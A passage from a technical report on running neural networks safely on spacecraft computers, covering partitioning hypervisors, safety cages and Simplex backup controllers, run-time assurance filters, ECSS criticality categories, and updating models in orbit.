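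Spacecraft engineers have begun to test partitioning kernels specifically for security. *Securely Partitioning Spacecraft Computing Resources* (2011) reports an early assessment of XtratuM for missions with several users. More recently, SYSGO, Airbus, Thales Alenia Space and ESA examined a version of PikeOS for NG-ULTRA, a European space processor. This version uses a memory protection unit, which checks addresses without translating them. *ESA Cybersecurity by Design for Mixed Criticality Embedded Systems* (Bartakovic, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2023) describes how the partners identified threats for typical missions, derived security requirements and tested them.

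All the tests passed, and Bartakovic and colleagues call the result proof that PikeOS has the features needed for secure applications on this type of processor. "Proof" is a strong word for tests run on a simulator, which the team used because ESA did not have the actual chip. Such a simulator does not reproduce a chip's exact timing, so the tests could not rule out timing channels. They also covered only about 10% of PikeOS's requirements, because the study dealt only with security. SYSGO's complete test suite for PikeOS is much larger, with 2,689 test procedures and 1.6 million lines of test code, roughly 64 for every line of certified kernel code.

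The partners recommend certifying the operating system separately from the system built on it. The operating system's supplier would provide evidence for the separation between partitions, and the system's developers would analyse the remaining risks, such as which partitions may communicate. The partners leave certification of a complete system for further study.

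## Wrong outputs that isolation lets through, and monitors that catch them

Even perfect isolation would let a learned component send a wrong value through its own port, such as a distance of 40 metres to a satellite that is 15 metres away. The health monitor would not detect the error, because the hypervisor's configuration has no rule about the distance to another satellite. Detecting it requires additional software that has such a rule and enough information to apply it.

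### What has to hold beyond partitioning

Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, examines what engineers would have to show to certify aircraft software components separately and then run them together. One requirement is partitioning, after which a faulty component can harm the others only by supplying faulty data or by doing its own job wrongly. Rushby deals with both through assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each team shows that its component meets its guarantees as long as the neighbouring components meet theirs. This reasoning is circular, and Rushby warns that it can be unsound if engineers apply it carelessly.

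Certification has to cover what happens after a failure as well as normal operation, so each component also needs weaker guarantees for abnormal cases. In Rushby's example, a thrust reverser uses data from the engine controller. It has to check that the data are intact and recent, and do something safe if they stop arriving or become corrupt. It may still assume a minimum, such as that the engine stays under control.

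For the distance estimator and the guidance software that uses it, the levels could look like this:

| Level | The estimator guarantees | Guidance guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A distance correct to within 5% | It completes the approach |
| 1 | Either a correct distance or a clear sign that it has none | It holds its position |
| 2 | Nothing: any value may arrive without warning | It does not hit the target |

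Rushby requires controlled failure, meaning that a fault in one component must not cause a worse fault in the next. If the estimator drops to level 1, guidance may drop to level 1 but no further. Nobody can promise that a neural network will drop no further than level 1, because its wrong distances look just like its right ones. Guidance has to avoid a collision even when the estimator is at level 2, so it needs the distance, or at least a safe lower limit on it, from another source.

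Failures can also make each other worse. If guidance reacts to a doubtful distance estimate by turning the spacecraft around to brake with its main thruster, the camera turns too and loses sight of the target. The next estimates are then worse, and guidance falls back further.

### How a model comes to be wrong

A common cause of wrong outputs is an input unlike the training data. ECSS gives the example of an image sensor that wears out until its pictures are darker than any in the training set. The designers may also have had few training images for some range of distances. In both cases the network still computes an output, because its formula gives a result for any image.

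An attacker can choose inputs that cause wrong outputs. Nesti and colleagues point out that changes too small for a person to notice can make a network give a wrong answer with very high confidence. Printed patches and 3D-printed objects can cause such errors without any access to the computer. A spacecraft inspecting someone else's satellite might therefore photograph a surface that the satellite's owner prepared to mislead it. Memory protection does not help, because the attack comes through the camera.

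Radiation can damage a model that worked correctly at launch. Suppose one weight is 0.05, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping the last bit changes it by less than one part in ten million. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁷, which will probably produce an absurd output that a simple range check can catch. Flipping the lowest bit of the exponent doubles the weight to 0.1, and the network may then give slightly wrong but believable distances until something reloads the weight. Making the memory page that holds the weights read-only stops programs from writing to it but doesn't stop radiation from flipping bits. Comparing a checksum of the weights with a stored value would reveal any of these flips.

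A sound model can also produce a wrong output if its sensor gives a wrong measurement. This is a particular problem when the safety monitor uses the same sensor, because the monitor then checks the output against the measurement that caused the error.

### Harm through the vehicle's own motion

A component can affect others through the vehicle without sending them anything. Rushby gives the example of the Concorde, whose tyres normally interact with the rest of the aircraft by carrying its weight and giving off heat after take-off. A disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, an interaction that no description of the normal interfaces would include.

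Wrong outputs from a satellite's attitude controller can affect the whole spacecraft. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first successful test of a learned attitude controller in orbit, on the 4.2 kg satellite InnoCube. The controller speeds up motor-driven flywheels, called reaction wheels, in one direction to turn the satellite in the other. According to the paper's failure analysis, a malfunctioning controller could spin the satellite at more than 20 degrees per second. This could strain the flexible antenna rods, weaken the radio link and reduce the power from the solar panels. On a partitioned computer, a complete loss of power would stop every partition, including those with no port to the controller.

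Correct commands can also cause trouble if they arrive at the wrong rate. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that issues pointing commands to a small satellite, as described in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. Before the flight, they ran the network on the flight processor, connected to a simulation of the satellite's motion. They found that it had to send commands less often, because the satellite needed time to settle between manoeuvres. Replaying recorded inputs, as the METASAT team did, would not have revealed this.

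### The safety cage

The European handbook proposes a safety cage for catching wrong outputs. Engineers first identify conditions under which the spacecraft can still avoid a catastrophe, such as a temperature that is too high for good performance but not yet destructive. For each condition, they write a rule that triggers an intervention before the situation gets worse. The intervention either blocks a change, for example by discarding a command, or forces one, for example by opening a switch. METASAT's interlocks work similarly around conventional software.

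ECSS illustrates the design process with a lunar lander whose network estimates its height to decide when to fire the engines. The cage concentrates on late firing, because that would crash the lander, whereas early firing wastes fuel, which the lander can survive if it has enough in reserve. The cage compares the network's estimate with one from a conventional algorithm running in parallel, and checks whether the current sensor data resemble the training data. When the estimates disagree, a referee chooses between them by fixed rules, and it can favour the conventional algorithm more strongly as the lander nears the ground. The handbook assumes that the network is the more precise of the two, so this rule gives up precision during the final metres, when the lander may need it most.

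In the second example, a rendezvous in orbit, a Kalman filter checks the network's distance estimates. The filter predicts the next value from the spacecraft's motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. If the network's estimate falls outside the filter's predicted range, the cage raises an alarm, and the fault-handling software either falls back on other sensors or steers the spacecraft away.

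How well this works depends on which measurements correct the filter, and ECSS does not specify them. Suppose the spacecraft approaches at 0.2 metres per second, the network reports a distance every half second, and the cage accepts any value within 30 cm of the prediction. If the reported distance jumps from 15 to 40 metres, the cage rejects the new value at once.

Now suppose the error instead grows by 5 cm with every image, starting when the target is 65 metres away, and the filter moves 30% of the way towards each accepted value. The filter's estimate then drifts with the network's output, and the gap between them settles at 5 / 0.3, or about 17 cm, which is too small to trigger the alarm. After 250 seconds the target is 15 metres away, but the network's output is 40 metres. If the filter used only an independent sensor, the gap would pass 30 cm at the seventh image, after 3.5 seconds.

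The handbook also advises "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". A second network adds its own unpredictable failures and may share the first network's failures. Two networks trained on the same images could well misjudge the same shadow. ECSS recommends building the cage from conventional software and hardware that engineers can qualify. It gives the example of a model that chooses the angle of the solar panels. Temperature sensors show which side of the spacecraft is in sunlight, which is enough to roughly check the model's choice.

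For models that issue commands, ECSS recommends by default that the safety monitor, or cage, run in step with the model. Partitioning helps against wrong outputs mainly by letting the integrator make this check unavoidable. The integrator gives the learned component a port to the monitor but none to the steering software, so a corrupted inference library could still send bad commands but could not bypass the monitor.

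### A safety cage in orbit

InnoCube carried a safety cage modelled on the handbook. It limited the wheels to 1,500 revolutions per minute on two axes and 700 on the third, limited their acceleration, and monitored the satellite's rotation. If a value passed its limit, the software disabled the controller and sent no further commands to the wheels until an operator reset it. The controller's first version had trained without a limit on rotation and might have tripped the cage on large turns, so Djebko and colleagues retrained it with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, half the cage's limit. ECSS recommends including the cage's rules in training.

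Lu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, reports that the learned controller brought all three axes to within one degree in all seven repeated manoeuvres in flight, while the satellite's ordinary controller did so in three. The comparison somewhat favours the learned controller, because the mission had never required such accuracy and nobody had tuned the ordinary controller for it. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) states that the monitor never intervened in the reported experiments. The flight therefore shows that the monitor left a working controller alone, but not whether it would have stopped a failing one in time. Lu asks for consistent reporting of fallbacks and broken limits, which engineers will need to judge the monitors on future flights.

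The cage and the controller also ran on the same 40 MHz microcontroller, and Djebko and colleagues describe no partitioning between them. A memory error in the controller might have disabled the cage as well.

### The Simplex pattern

The safety cage does not specify what takes over when the monitor rejects an output. The Simplex architecture, which researchers proposed in 1994 for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, uses a simple backup controller. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a safety monitor checks the system's state and switches control to the backup before the state becomes unrecoverable.

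The two ground experiments by Nesti and colleagues combine Simplex with partitioning. In both, the CLARE hypervisor isolates Linux and the network from the trusted software. The journal version, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), adds a discussion of how errors in the rover's distance sensor could cause false alarms or missed obstacles. It also discloses that three of its seven authors have financial ties to Accelerat, the company behind CLARE.

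In the first experiment, a motor turns a horizontal arm, and the controller has to balance a pole that swings freely at the end of it. Linux runs on three processor cores, and a small real-time operating system runs on the fourth. Only the real-time side can read the angles or drive the motor. Every 4 milliseconds it sends the state to Linux through one port, and a neural network there returns a motor command through another. The safety monitor runs every 2 milliseconds. It checks the state of the pendulum and whether the network's latest message is fresh, so it also detects when the network runs late.

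To decide when to switch, the monitor needs to know from which states the backup controller can still recover. The true boundary of this region is unknown, so Nesti and colleagues fitted an ellipsoid inside it. They write the state as x, a list of the two angles and their speeds, and compute a single number

x′Px

where P is a matrix of constants that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The number is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. When it reaches 1, the backup controller takes over. The network regains control only when the number falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

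The same rule could guard a satellite's pointing. Suppose the backup controller can recover from an error of 10 degrees if the satellite is not turning, or from a rotation of 1 degree per second if the error is zero. A simple version of the number is then

(error / 10)² + (rotation / 1)²

At an error of 6 degrees and a rotation of 0.5 degrees per second, this gives 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, and the network stays in control. At 9 degrees and 0.6 degrees per second, it gives 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17, and the backup controller takes over. The backup keeps control until the satellite is nearly on target, for example at 2 degrees and 0.2 degrees per second, which gives 0.08. The rule does not refer to the network, so developers can replace the network without designing a new monitor.

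When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup controller, which steadied the pendulum. The monitor then returned control to the network.

The second experiment used a wheeled rover in a corridor. The rover measures distances with a LiDAR, a scanner that times reflected laser pulses. Its monitor defines three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, one in the middle zone limits it to 1 metre per second, and one in the inner zone stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. Nesti and colleagues found the limits by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the floor.

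Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond LiDAR cycle. In another test, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. The monitor slowed it in the zones near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision or an emergency stop. They admit that this was not a proper cyberattack. It tested the monitor's response to excessive speed, but an attacker inside Linux would also look for weaknesses in the hypervisor and the ports.

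### How far these experiments reach

For the pendulum, the longest time from reading the state to receiving the network's command in 10,000 samples was 3,976 microseconds, which left only 24 microseconds, or 0.6%, of the 4,000-microsecond period. The shortest time was 289 microseconds, so the time varied by a factor of almost 14.

At one sample per period, 10,000 samples cover only 40 seconds of operation. If the samples were independent, seeing no overrun in 10,000 would rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At 250 cycles per second, that rate would mean an overrun every 13 seconds on average. The longest observed time therefore cannot be used as the worst-case execution time. An overrun would not necessarily topple the pendulum, because the monitor detects a missing message, but the designers have to rely on that check.

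A more serious gap is that the monitor checks only the present state, while the next command could make the following state unrecoverable. In the satellite example, an error of 9.5 degrees and a rotation of 0.2 degrees per second give a number of 0.94, so the monitor accepts the network's next command. If that command raises the rotation to 1.2 degrees per second over the next second, the error grows to 10.2 degrees and the number rises to 2.5. The backup controller then takes over too late, unless the true recoverable region is much larger than the ellipsoid.

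Nesti and colleagues note that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left the prediction out because time and computing resources were limited and the ellipsoid was conservative. They report that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's edge in simulation, varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no unrecoverable states, but they acknowledge that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

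The rover has different weaknesses. Its trusted side runs a reduced version of Linux and ROS 2, a large software framework for robots, and Nesti and colleagues mention occasional unexpected behaviour from ROS 2. Isolation protects this software from the network but does not make the software dependable enough for a critical function. The monitor and the network also use the same LiDAR, so if it reported an obstacle as farther away than it was, the network could drive the rover towards the obstacle and the monitor would allow it. The journal version recommends a separate check for sensor faults.

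Both networks are tiny. The pendulum's has 769 parameters, and the rover's has about 10,700 and takes only three distances as input. They ran on ordinary processor cores, so the experiments avoided the problems of sharing an accelerator. A network that estimates distance from images would take longer, and its timing would probably vary more. The monitor's computation would not grow with the network, though. On the pendulum, computing x′Px took at most 0.4 microseconds.

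### Correcting commands on space processors

Switching replaces the network's command completely. A gentler method changes a dangerous command only as much as safety requires. Both belong to run-time assurance, the usual name in American work for monitors that can intervene in control. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, measured whether space computers can run such a filter fast enough. Their test case is a 12 kg spacecraft that inspects another one under the control of a neural network. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

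choose the command u closest to the network's command, such that u satisfies every safety constraint

One constraint makes the spacecraft slow down as it gets closer. Suppose, for example, that the closing speed may be at most 0.1 + 0.01 × distance, in metres and seconds. At 15 metres the limit is 0.25 metres per second, so a spacecraft closing at 0.2 has a margin of 0.05. The filter lets this margin shrink by at most a tenth each second, or 0.005. The approach already reduces the margin by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 each second, because the limit falls with distance. That leaves 0.003, so the filter allows an acceleration towards the target of at most 0.003 metres per second squared. It would reduce a network output of 0.02 to 0.003 and pass an output of 0.001 unchanged.

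The filter needs the true distance. If it used the network's wrong estimate of 40 metres, the speed limit would be 0.5 metres per second and the margin 0.3. The filter would then allow an acceleration of up to 0.028 and pass the dangerous request for 0.02 unchanged, even though its mathematics was correct. A filter can therefore guard a learned controller that receives reliable measurements, but it can't protect against a learned sensor that supplies the filter's own input.

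Dunlap and colleagues compared three versions. The explicit filter uses constraints that engineers have worked out in advance, as in the example. The implicit filter simulates the backup controller for the next 20 seconds and checks that the spacecraft would stay safe, which goes well beyond the one-step prediction missing from the pendulum. The discrete filter checks the state at the next time step, which usually requires a slower type of solver. They ran each on the Unibap iX10, a radiation-tolerant computer, and on three commercial Nvidia boards. The table gives times for the filter alone:

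| Filter | Typical time on the iX10 | Longest on the iX10 | Longest on the Nvidia boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms | 148 ms |
| Implicit | 0.5–5.6 ms | 9.2 ms | 543 ms |
| Discrete | 3.9–14.9 ms | 60 s, when the solver stopped | 579 ms |

The neural network took at most 0.16 ms on the iX10, so the filter usually takes longer than the controller it guards. Dunlap and colleagues estimate that the inspection task needs at most ten commands per second, which allows 100 ms for each. They conclude that every version except the discrete one is fast enough on all the computers. This is true on the iX10, but their results contradict it for the Nvidia boards, where one explicit run took 148 ms and one implicit run took 543 ms. Both runs started from states that might already have been unsafe, where a delay would matter most.

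The discrete filter usually finished within 15 ms, but in some cases it had found no answer after a minute. Software in a partition would therefore need a fixed time limit and a safe command to send when the limit expires.

The filters have not been tested on slower chips, though Dunlap and colleagues planned to repeat the tests on radiation-hardened processors. The iX10 runs at 3.6 GHz, 18 times the 200 MHz clock speed of a GR740. Scaling by clock speed alone, which is crude, would raise the explicit filter's longest time to about 8 ms and the implicit filter's to about 166 ms. The explicit filter would probably still fit in a 20 ms window, but the implicit one would miss the 100 ms target even with a core to itself.

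### Tripping too often or too late

ECSS wants a cage that blocks harmful outputs without preventing useful work. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only two metres wide. They accepted less protection at the sides so that the rover could complete its task.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up. Suppose a monitor checks ten outputs per second during a half-hour approach and wrongly rejects one in 10,000. It makes 18,000 checks, so it will interrupt the approach 1.8 times on average. Requiring three rejections in a row would delay a justified intervention by only 0.2 seconds, and it would nearly eliminate false alarms if they were independent. But glare from the Sun can spoil many consecutive images and cause three false alarms in a row.

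Sensor faults also cause false alarms. One of InnoCube's wheel sensors once recorded a false jump of about 185 revolutions per minute (rpm) on the axis with the 700 rpm limit. A monitor that acted on a single reading could have shut down a healthy controller at a true speed of 515 rpm.

The satellite flight by Hobbs and colleagues shows how hard it can be to define a failure. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. A watchdog named BetterNet monitored the network's internal activity and predicted whether it would meet both requirements. The prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

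However, the network was right to turn away from the target, because the Sun had moved close to that direction and the sensor needed protection. A monitor that switched to a backup controller whenever the prediction fell would have replaced the network while it was handling this conflict correctly. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish hard limits, which the spacecraft must never break, from soft limits, which it may break if it has no alternative. A switch to the backup controller should depend mainly on the hard limits.

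BetterNet is itself a statistical model fitted to simulation data, so relying on it alone would conflict with the handbook's advice against using machine learning to guard machine learning. It seems better suited to warning operators early, while a simple rule based on the angle to the Sun triggers any intervention. The satellite's design also provides for guardrails that enforce such limits, but Hobbs and colleagues have not yet published how the guardrails performed.

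### Switching safely, and tasks without a simple backup

Switching to a backup controller can itself cause harm. ECSS warns that the move from an unsafe state to a safe one may pass through other unsafe states. For example, if the monitor orders the satellite with the Sun-sensitive instrument to turn its solar panels towards the Sun, the shortest turn might sweep the instrument across the Sun. Engineers therefore have to check the whole path from every state in which a switch could occur. Alternating too often between two controllers can also make the system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own.

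Switching off the actuators can also cause harm. When a reaction wheel stops, its rotation passes to the satellite. Based on the wheel and satellite data that Djebko and colleagues published, a wheel stopping from 1,500 revolutions per minute would leave InnoCube turning at about 12 degrees per second. On the axis with the limit of 700, the satellite resists rotation much less and would turn at about 24 degrees per second. That exceeds the cage's limit of 20, so operators should slow this wheel before they switch it off.

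InnoCube could safely do nothing after a fault because its panels produce enough power even while it tumbles. The rover could stop. A spacecraft near another one can't hold its position by braking, but it can usually fly a planned escape manoeuvre if it still has fuel and a rough estimate of the other spacecraft's position. A lunar lander has no such option in the last seconds of its descent, once it is too low to abort.

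Simplex is hardest to apply where the network does something no simple program can do. A backup controller can balance a pole with a few multiplications, but there may be no simple way to recognise a damaged satellite in a camera image. The designers can add a different sensor, such as a laser range finder, which gives up part of the saving in mass and power, or they can ask a person on the ground to decide. InnoCube's operators had at most about 12 minutes of contact per pass, which was enough to reset an experiment but would not help during a fast approach.

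Where neither is possible, a project can restrict the network to phases in which the spacecraft can still retreat safely. For example, the distance estimator could guide the approach as far as a fixed holding point, and the spacecraft would continue only if an independent measurement agreed with the estimate. The holding point has to be far enough out to allow for the estimator's worst error, which engineers can't know for images unlike any they have tested. The independent measurement therefore also has to detect when the spacecraft reaches the holding point.

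## Criticality categories, qualification and the choice of a separate computer

A safety monitor or backup controller limits the harm from a wrong output. It can also make the learned component easier to qualify, because European engineers may take this protection into account when they assign criticality categories. Isolation alone spares the learned component from having to meet the category of the software it shares a computer with, but it doesn't lower the component's own category.

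### How engineers assign categories A to D

Under the ECSS (2017) dependability standard, engineers start with the function that a program performs, such as keeping a safe distance from another spacecraft. They rate the function by the worst consequence of its failure, assuming it has no backup. They then look for a compensating provision, meaning hardware, other software or an operator procedure that can prevent a failure caused by the software or limit the damage.

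| Worst consequence | Example | Category if the software is the only means | Category with a compensating provision | Category of the provision, if it is software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of life | A | B | A |
| Critical | Loss of the mission | B | C | B |
| Major | Major degradation of the mission | C | D | C |
| Minor | Minor degradation of the mission | D | D | – |

A provision such as a backup lowers the category by one step, and adding a second does not lower it further. A neural network that could contribute to a death therefore never falls below category B, however many backups it has.

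Engineers must demonstrate that the provision works in all conditions, although they may assume that it has not failed. The provision must also have enough time to act in every situation. Engineers must not use the probability of a software failure to choose the category, so a developer can't justify a lower category by showing that a network was right on 99.99% of its test images. That figure would in any case hold only for images like those in the test.

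Engineers can sometimes get a lower category by describing the function more precisely. Suppose a spacecraft uses a network only until it reaches a holding point 200 metres from its target. If an error before that point could end the mission but not cause a collision, the team can rate long-range navigation as critical and only the final approach as catastrophic. ECSS doesn't count this division as a compensating provision, but warns that too coarse a breakdown can make the category stricter than necessary.

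### A rendezvous and a lunar landing

Two examples from the machine-learning handbook fall in different rows of the table. ECSS treats a collision during an orbital rendezvous as catastrophic, and a crash of the lunar lander as probably critical.

In the rendezvous, a network that was the only source of the distance would be category A. If the team adds a laser range finder, with conventional software that checks the distance and can steer the spacecraft away, the network is category B and the conventional software is category A. In the lander, the network that estimates height is category C and its conventional fallback is category B.

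The fallback is therefore always the more demanding program to develop, so it should be kept small. Category A is difficult even for conventional software. *Methodology and Tooling to Promote Flight Software to ECSS Category A* criticises the testing of earlier European projects, including a unit of ATV, the cargo ship that supplied the International Space Station. The ATV team did not use MC/DC, a strict form of test coverage that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

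A hardware cut-off or an operational procedure avoids the need for category A software. For example, operators could approve a manoeuvre that a network proposed the day before. A fallback must always have time to act, so operators could not serve as one in the last minute of an approach.

The distance needed to stop depends strongly on speed. Suppose the fallback takes 0.6 seconds to detect a wrong distance and can then brake at 0.02 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 0.2 metres per second, the spacecraft travels 0.12 metres before braking and 0.2² / (2 × 0.02) = 1 metre while braking. At 2 metres per second, these distances are 1.2 metres and 100 metres. A fallback that works at the planned speed is therefore not enough if the network's error could cause a much faster approach.

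### What the project has to show about isolation

These lower categories depend on preventing the model's failures from affecting the fallback. The software product assurance standard (ECSS, 2025) requires that if a program could cause a more critical one to fail, through a spreading fault or a shared resource, both take the higher category. Without evidence of isolation, the rendezvous network would return to category A and the lander's network to category B.

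ECSS names separate hardware, isolation of software processes and a ban on shared memory as ways to prevent such failures. Partitioning is therefore an accepted method, but the project still has to show that it works on the computer in question. For the rendezvous, the evidence has to cover at least four paths from the network to the fallback:

| Path | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Memory and devices | The page tables, device assignments and IOMMU settings keep the network out of the fallback's memory and hardware |
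| Processor time | The fallback meets its deadline with the most disruptive permitted software on the other cores |
| Data | The fallback gets its distance from the range finder, and a bad message from the network cannot crash it |
| Shared services | No input/output partition or driver that both need can fail because of the network |

Partitioning provides the mechanisms for the first path and part of the second. Interference between cores has to be measured and limited separately, and the designers have to secure the data path themselves.

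The hypervisor must meet the fallback's category, because its failure could disable the fallback. The XtratuM campaign on the LEON3 aimed at category B, which would suit the lander but fall one level short for the rendezvous. The same applies to CNES's input/output server, which is qualified at level B. A team could still use these products in the rendezvous, but it would have to produce the missing evidence for category A.

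The rule on spreading failures also applies inside the learned component's partition. If Linux crashes, the network stops, so Linux and the inference framework have to meet the network's category. With partitioning, they don't have to meet category A in the rendezvous, but they would still have to meet category B. When a project reuses existing software, ECSS requires an analysis of its requirements, design documents, test coverage and known security weaknesses, including those in the libraries it depends on. Linux with a general-purpose framework is poorly suited to such an analysis. A small inference engine, or C code generated from the network, is much more realistic at category B.

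### The limits of the machine-learning handbook

The handbook excludes category A, so it does not cover a network that is the only protection against a catastrophe. It also does not cover a second network used as the fallback in the rendezvous, because that network would be category A. The first network can be category B only because its fallback is conventional software, which engineers know how to develop at category A.

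ECSS advises limiting the hardware that a category B model shares with its safety cage, and gives the power supply, memory and data interfaces as examples. Running both on one partitioned computer follows this advice only in part. The two programs have separate memory areas but usually use the same memory chips. The integrator can give them separate sensors, but they share a power supply and a processor.

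A system can meet Rushby's criterion even if a breakdown of the shared processor would stop every partition at once. That makes the criterion less reassuring for a neural network and its fallback, because the fallback is supposed to work when the network does not. The usual duplicate computer can take over, but neither program runs while the duplicate starts. The team therefore has to show that the spacecraft can survive that gap at every point of the approach.

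The handbook's wording is a suggestion, so a project can put both programs on one partitioned computer if it justifies the choice. The choice is easiest to justify on a single core, or if the other cores stay idle while the fallback runs.

Isolation also does not settle how developers should qualify the network itself. The PASSIONS Consortium's *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-board Software* (2023), a study for ESA, found that the usual criticality analysis needs no significant change for machine learning. For highly critical systems, it calls for formal verification, tests and a safety cage. But it also found that the available verification tools handle only particular kinds of network and are not mature enough for industrial use. A project using a large image network would probably be unable to follow this advice.

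*Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain*, a Thales Alenia Space presentation (Petrucci, 2025), proposes different evidence for each category. Category C would need basic testing and documentation. Category B would also need checks of the training data and an assessment of the model by an independent team. The proposal goes further than the handbook by including category A, which would need formal verification, redundancy and continuous monitoring. Petrucci lists the resources needed for formal verification as an unsolved problem.

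### One partitioned computer or two computers

The alternative is a fast, less reliable computer for the network beside a radiation-hardened main computer for the fallback and other critical software.

| | One partitioned computer | Separate computer for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | No extra unit | An extra board or box, with cables and power conversion |
| Power | A larger main computer may draw more all the time | Operators can switch the second computer off |
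| Speed | Limited to processors that critical software can rely on | A fast commercial processor is possible |
| Common failures | Processor, hypervisor, memory chips, power supply | Mainly the spacecraft's power system and shared sensors |
| Interface | Ports on one computer | A data link between two clocks, with drivers at both ends |
| Qualification | Hypervisor, configuration and interference, at the fallback's category | The link, and the second computer's hardware |

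How much the extra mass matters depends on the spacecraft. A 1.5 kg second computer would add 0.3% to the mass of a 500 kg satellite, but 36% to the mass of the 4.2 kg InnoCube. The second computer does not always need a duplicate, because the fallback has to handle the loss of the network anyway.

Adding a second computer for the network can use less energy than making the main computer fast enough to run it. A second computer that draws 15 watts for half an hour a day would use 7.5 watt-hours daily. If the faster main computer drew just 2 watts more around the clock, it would use an extra 48 watt-hours. The power system would still have to supply the 15 watts while the second computer is running, which may be difficult during a manoeuvre.

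A network can often run faster on a separate computer, because on a partitioned one it has to use the processor that the critical software needs. The Unibap iX10 on which Dunlap and colleagues tested their filters, for example, has a clock speed many times that of a GR740.

The faster computer may fail more often. The one in Bredereke's example can crash a few times a day. A crash hardly matters when the computer is sorting images, since it can restart and process them later. In a rendezvous, however, three crashes a day at random times would interrupt about 6% of half-hour approaches, which would then have to continue on the fallback or end early.

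Separate hardware does not guarantee complete isolation. A short circuit in the second computer could pull down the spacecraft's power supply unless a current limiter disconnects it. The main computer has to reject SpaceWire commands that write directly to its memory, or confine them to a buffer. The two computers' clocks also have to agree, because at 0.2 metres per second a one-second difference would put an extrapolated distance off by 20 cm.

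These interfaces are still easier to analyse than a shared multicore processor. If the camera connects directly to the second computer, only short messages containing distances need to cross the link. The neural network's memory traffic and use of an accelerator cannot delay the fallback, and the project needs no hypervisor to separate the two. But the project has to test another unit for vibration, temperature and radiation, which partitioning avoids.

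A separate computer is usually the better choice for the rendezvous, because the fallback is category A and producing evidence of isolation at that category would be expensive. An image network also probably needs a fast processor or an accelerator. A satellite that already has a payload computer can run the network there for little extra mass.

A single partitioned computer is more attractive for the lander if its neural network is small enough to run on an ordinary core or an AI unit inside such a core. The fallback is then category B, which existing hypervisor evidence can support. Partitioning also suits very small satellites and functions of category C or D, where a second computer could cost more than the function is worth. If several learned components share a separate computer, partitions on that computer can keep a fault in one component from stopping the others.

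### Updating a model in orbit

Operators may want to replace a model after launch, for example because a worn camera produces darker images. ECSS strongly advises that the design include a secure way to upload either new parameters or the whole algorithm with its parameters. Operators should also keep the old version.

If developers change only the learned component's partition, the hypervisor, the configuration table and all other partitions stay bit-for-bit identical, which checksums can confirm. Their test results for memory protection and correct function remain valid. ECSS requires new regression tests of critical software when the functions of the underlying hardware or the tools that generate the software's code change. A new model in another partition changes neither, as long as nobody rebuilds the critical programs.

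ECSS also requires engineers to analyse whether critical software needs further verification when its operating environment changes. A new model that uses shared memory differently is arguably such a change. The amount of rechecking depends on what the update contains:

| Update | Run time | Memory | Delay to other cores | Monitor limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, same network structure | Confirm | Usually unchanged | Usually unchanged | Check again |
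| New network structure | Measure again | Calculate peak use again | Measure again | Check again |
| New inference library | Measure again | Measure again | Measure again | Check again |

Suppose the distance estimator gets a larger network that needs 170 ms of processor time instead of 130 ms. With 40 ms windows in a 100 ms frame, its worst-case response rises from 370 ms to 60 × 5 + 170 = 470 ms. The hypervisor raises no error, because the window has not changed. But an image taken at 90 ms now produces an estimate at 560 ms instead of 460 ms. Attitude control reads it at 600 ms instead of 500 ms, so the data are one frame older. The team has to check that the control software can tolerate this.

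The monitor's limits can also become unsuitable when the network is replaced. Suppose the cage rejects distances more than 30 cm from its prediction, and the old network's errors had a standard deviation of 6 cm. The limit was then five standard deviations away, and normally distributed errors almost never exceed that. If the new network is better on dark images but has a standard deviation of 10 cm overall, the limit is only three standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.27%. A half-hour approach with two estimates per second has 3,600 checks, so the cage would reject about ten estimates.

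The operators could widen the limit, but it is part of the fallback, which is category A in the rendezvous, so changing it means repeating part of the most demanding verification on the spacecraft. Retraining the network until it fits the existing limit is usually better.

A network with five million four-byte parameters is 20 MB, so uploading it at 64 kilobits per second takes about 42 minutes, spread over four 12-minute passes. The partition needs room to store the incomplete file while the old model keeps running. A checksum can confirm that the file arrived intact, but not who sent it. ECSS also requires a way to prove authenticity, which matters because an altered model could produce harmful outputs without breaking any isolation.

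### Running the new model beside the old one

The safest way to introduce a new model is to run it in the background first, alongside the old one. ECSS calls this shadow deployment. Both models process the same inputs, but the spacecraft uses only the old model's outputs while developers on the ground compare the results.

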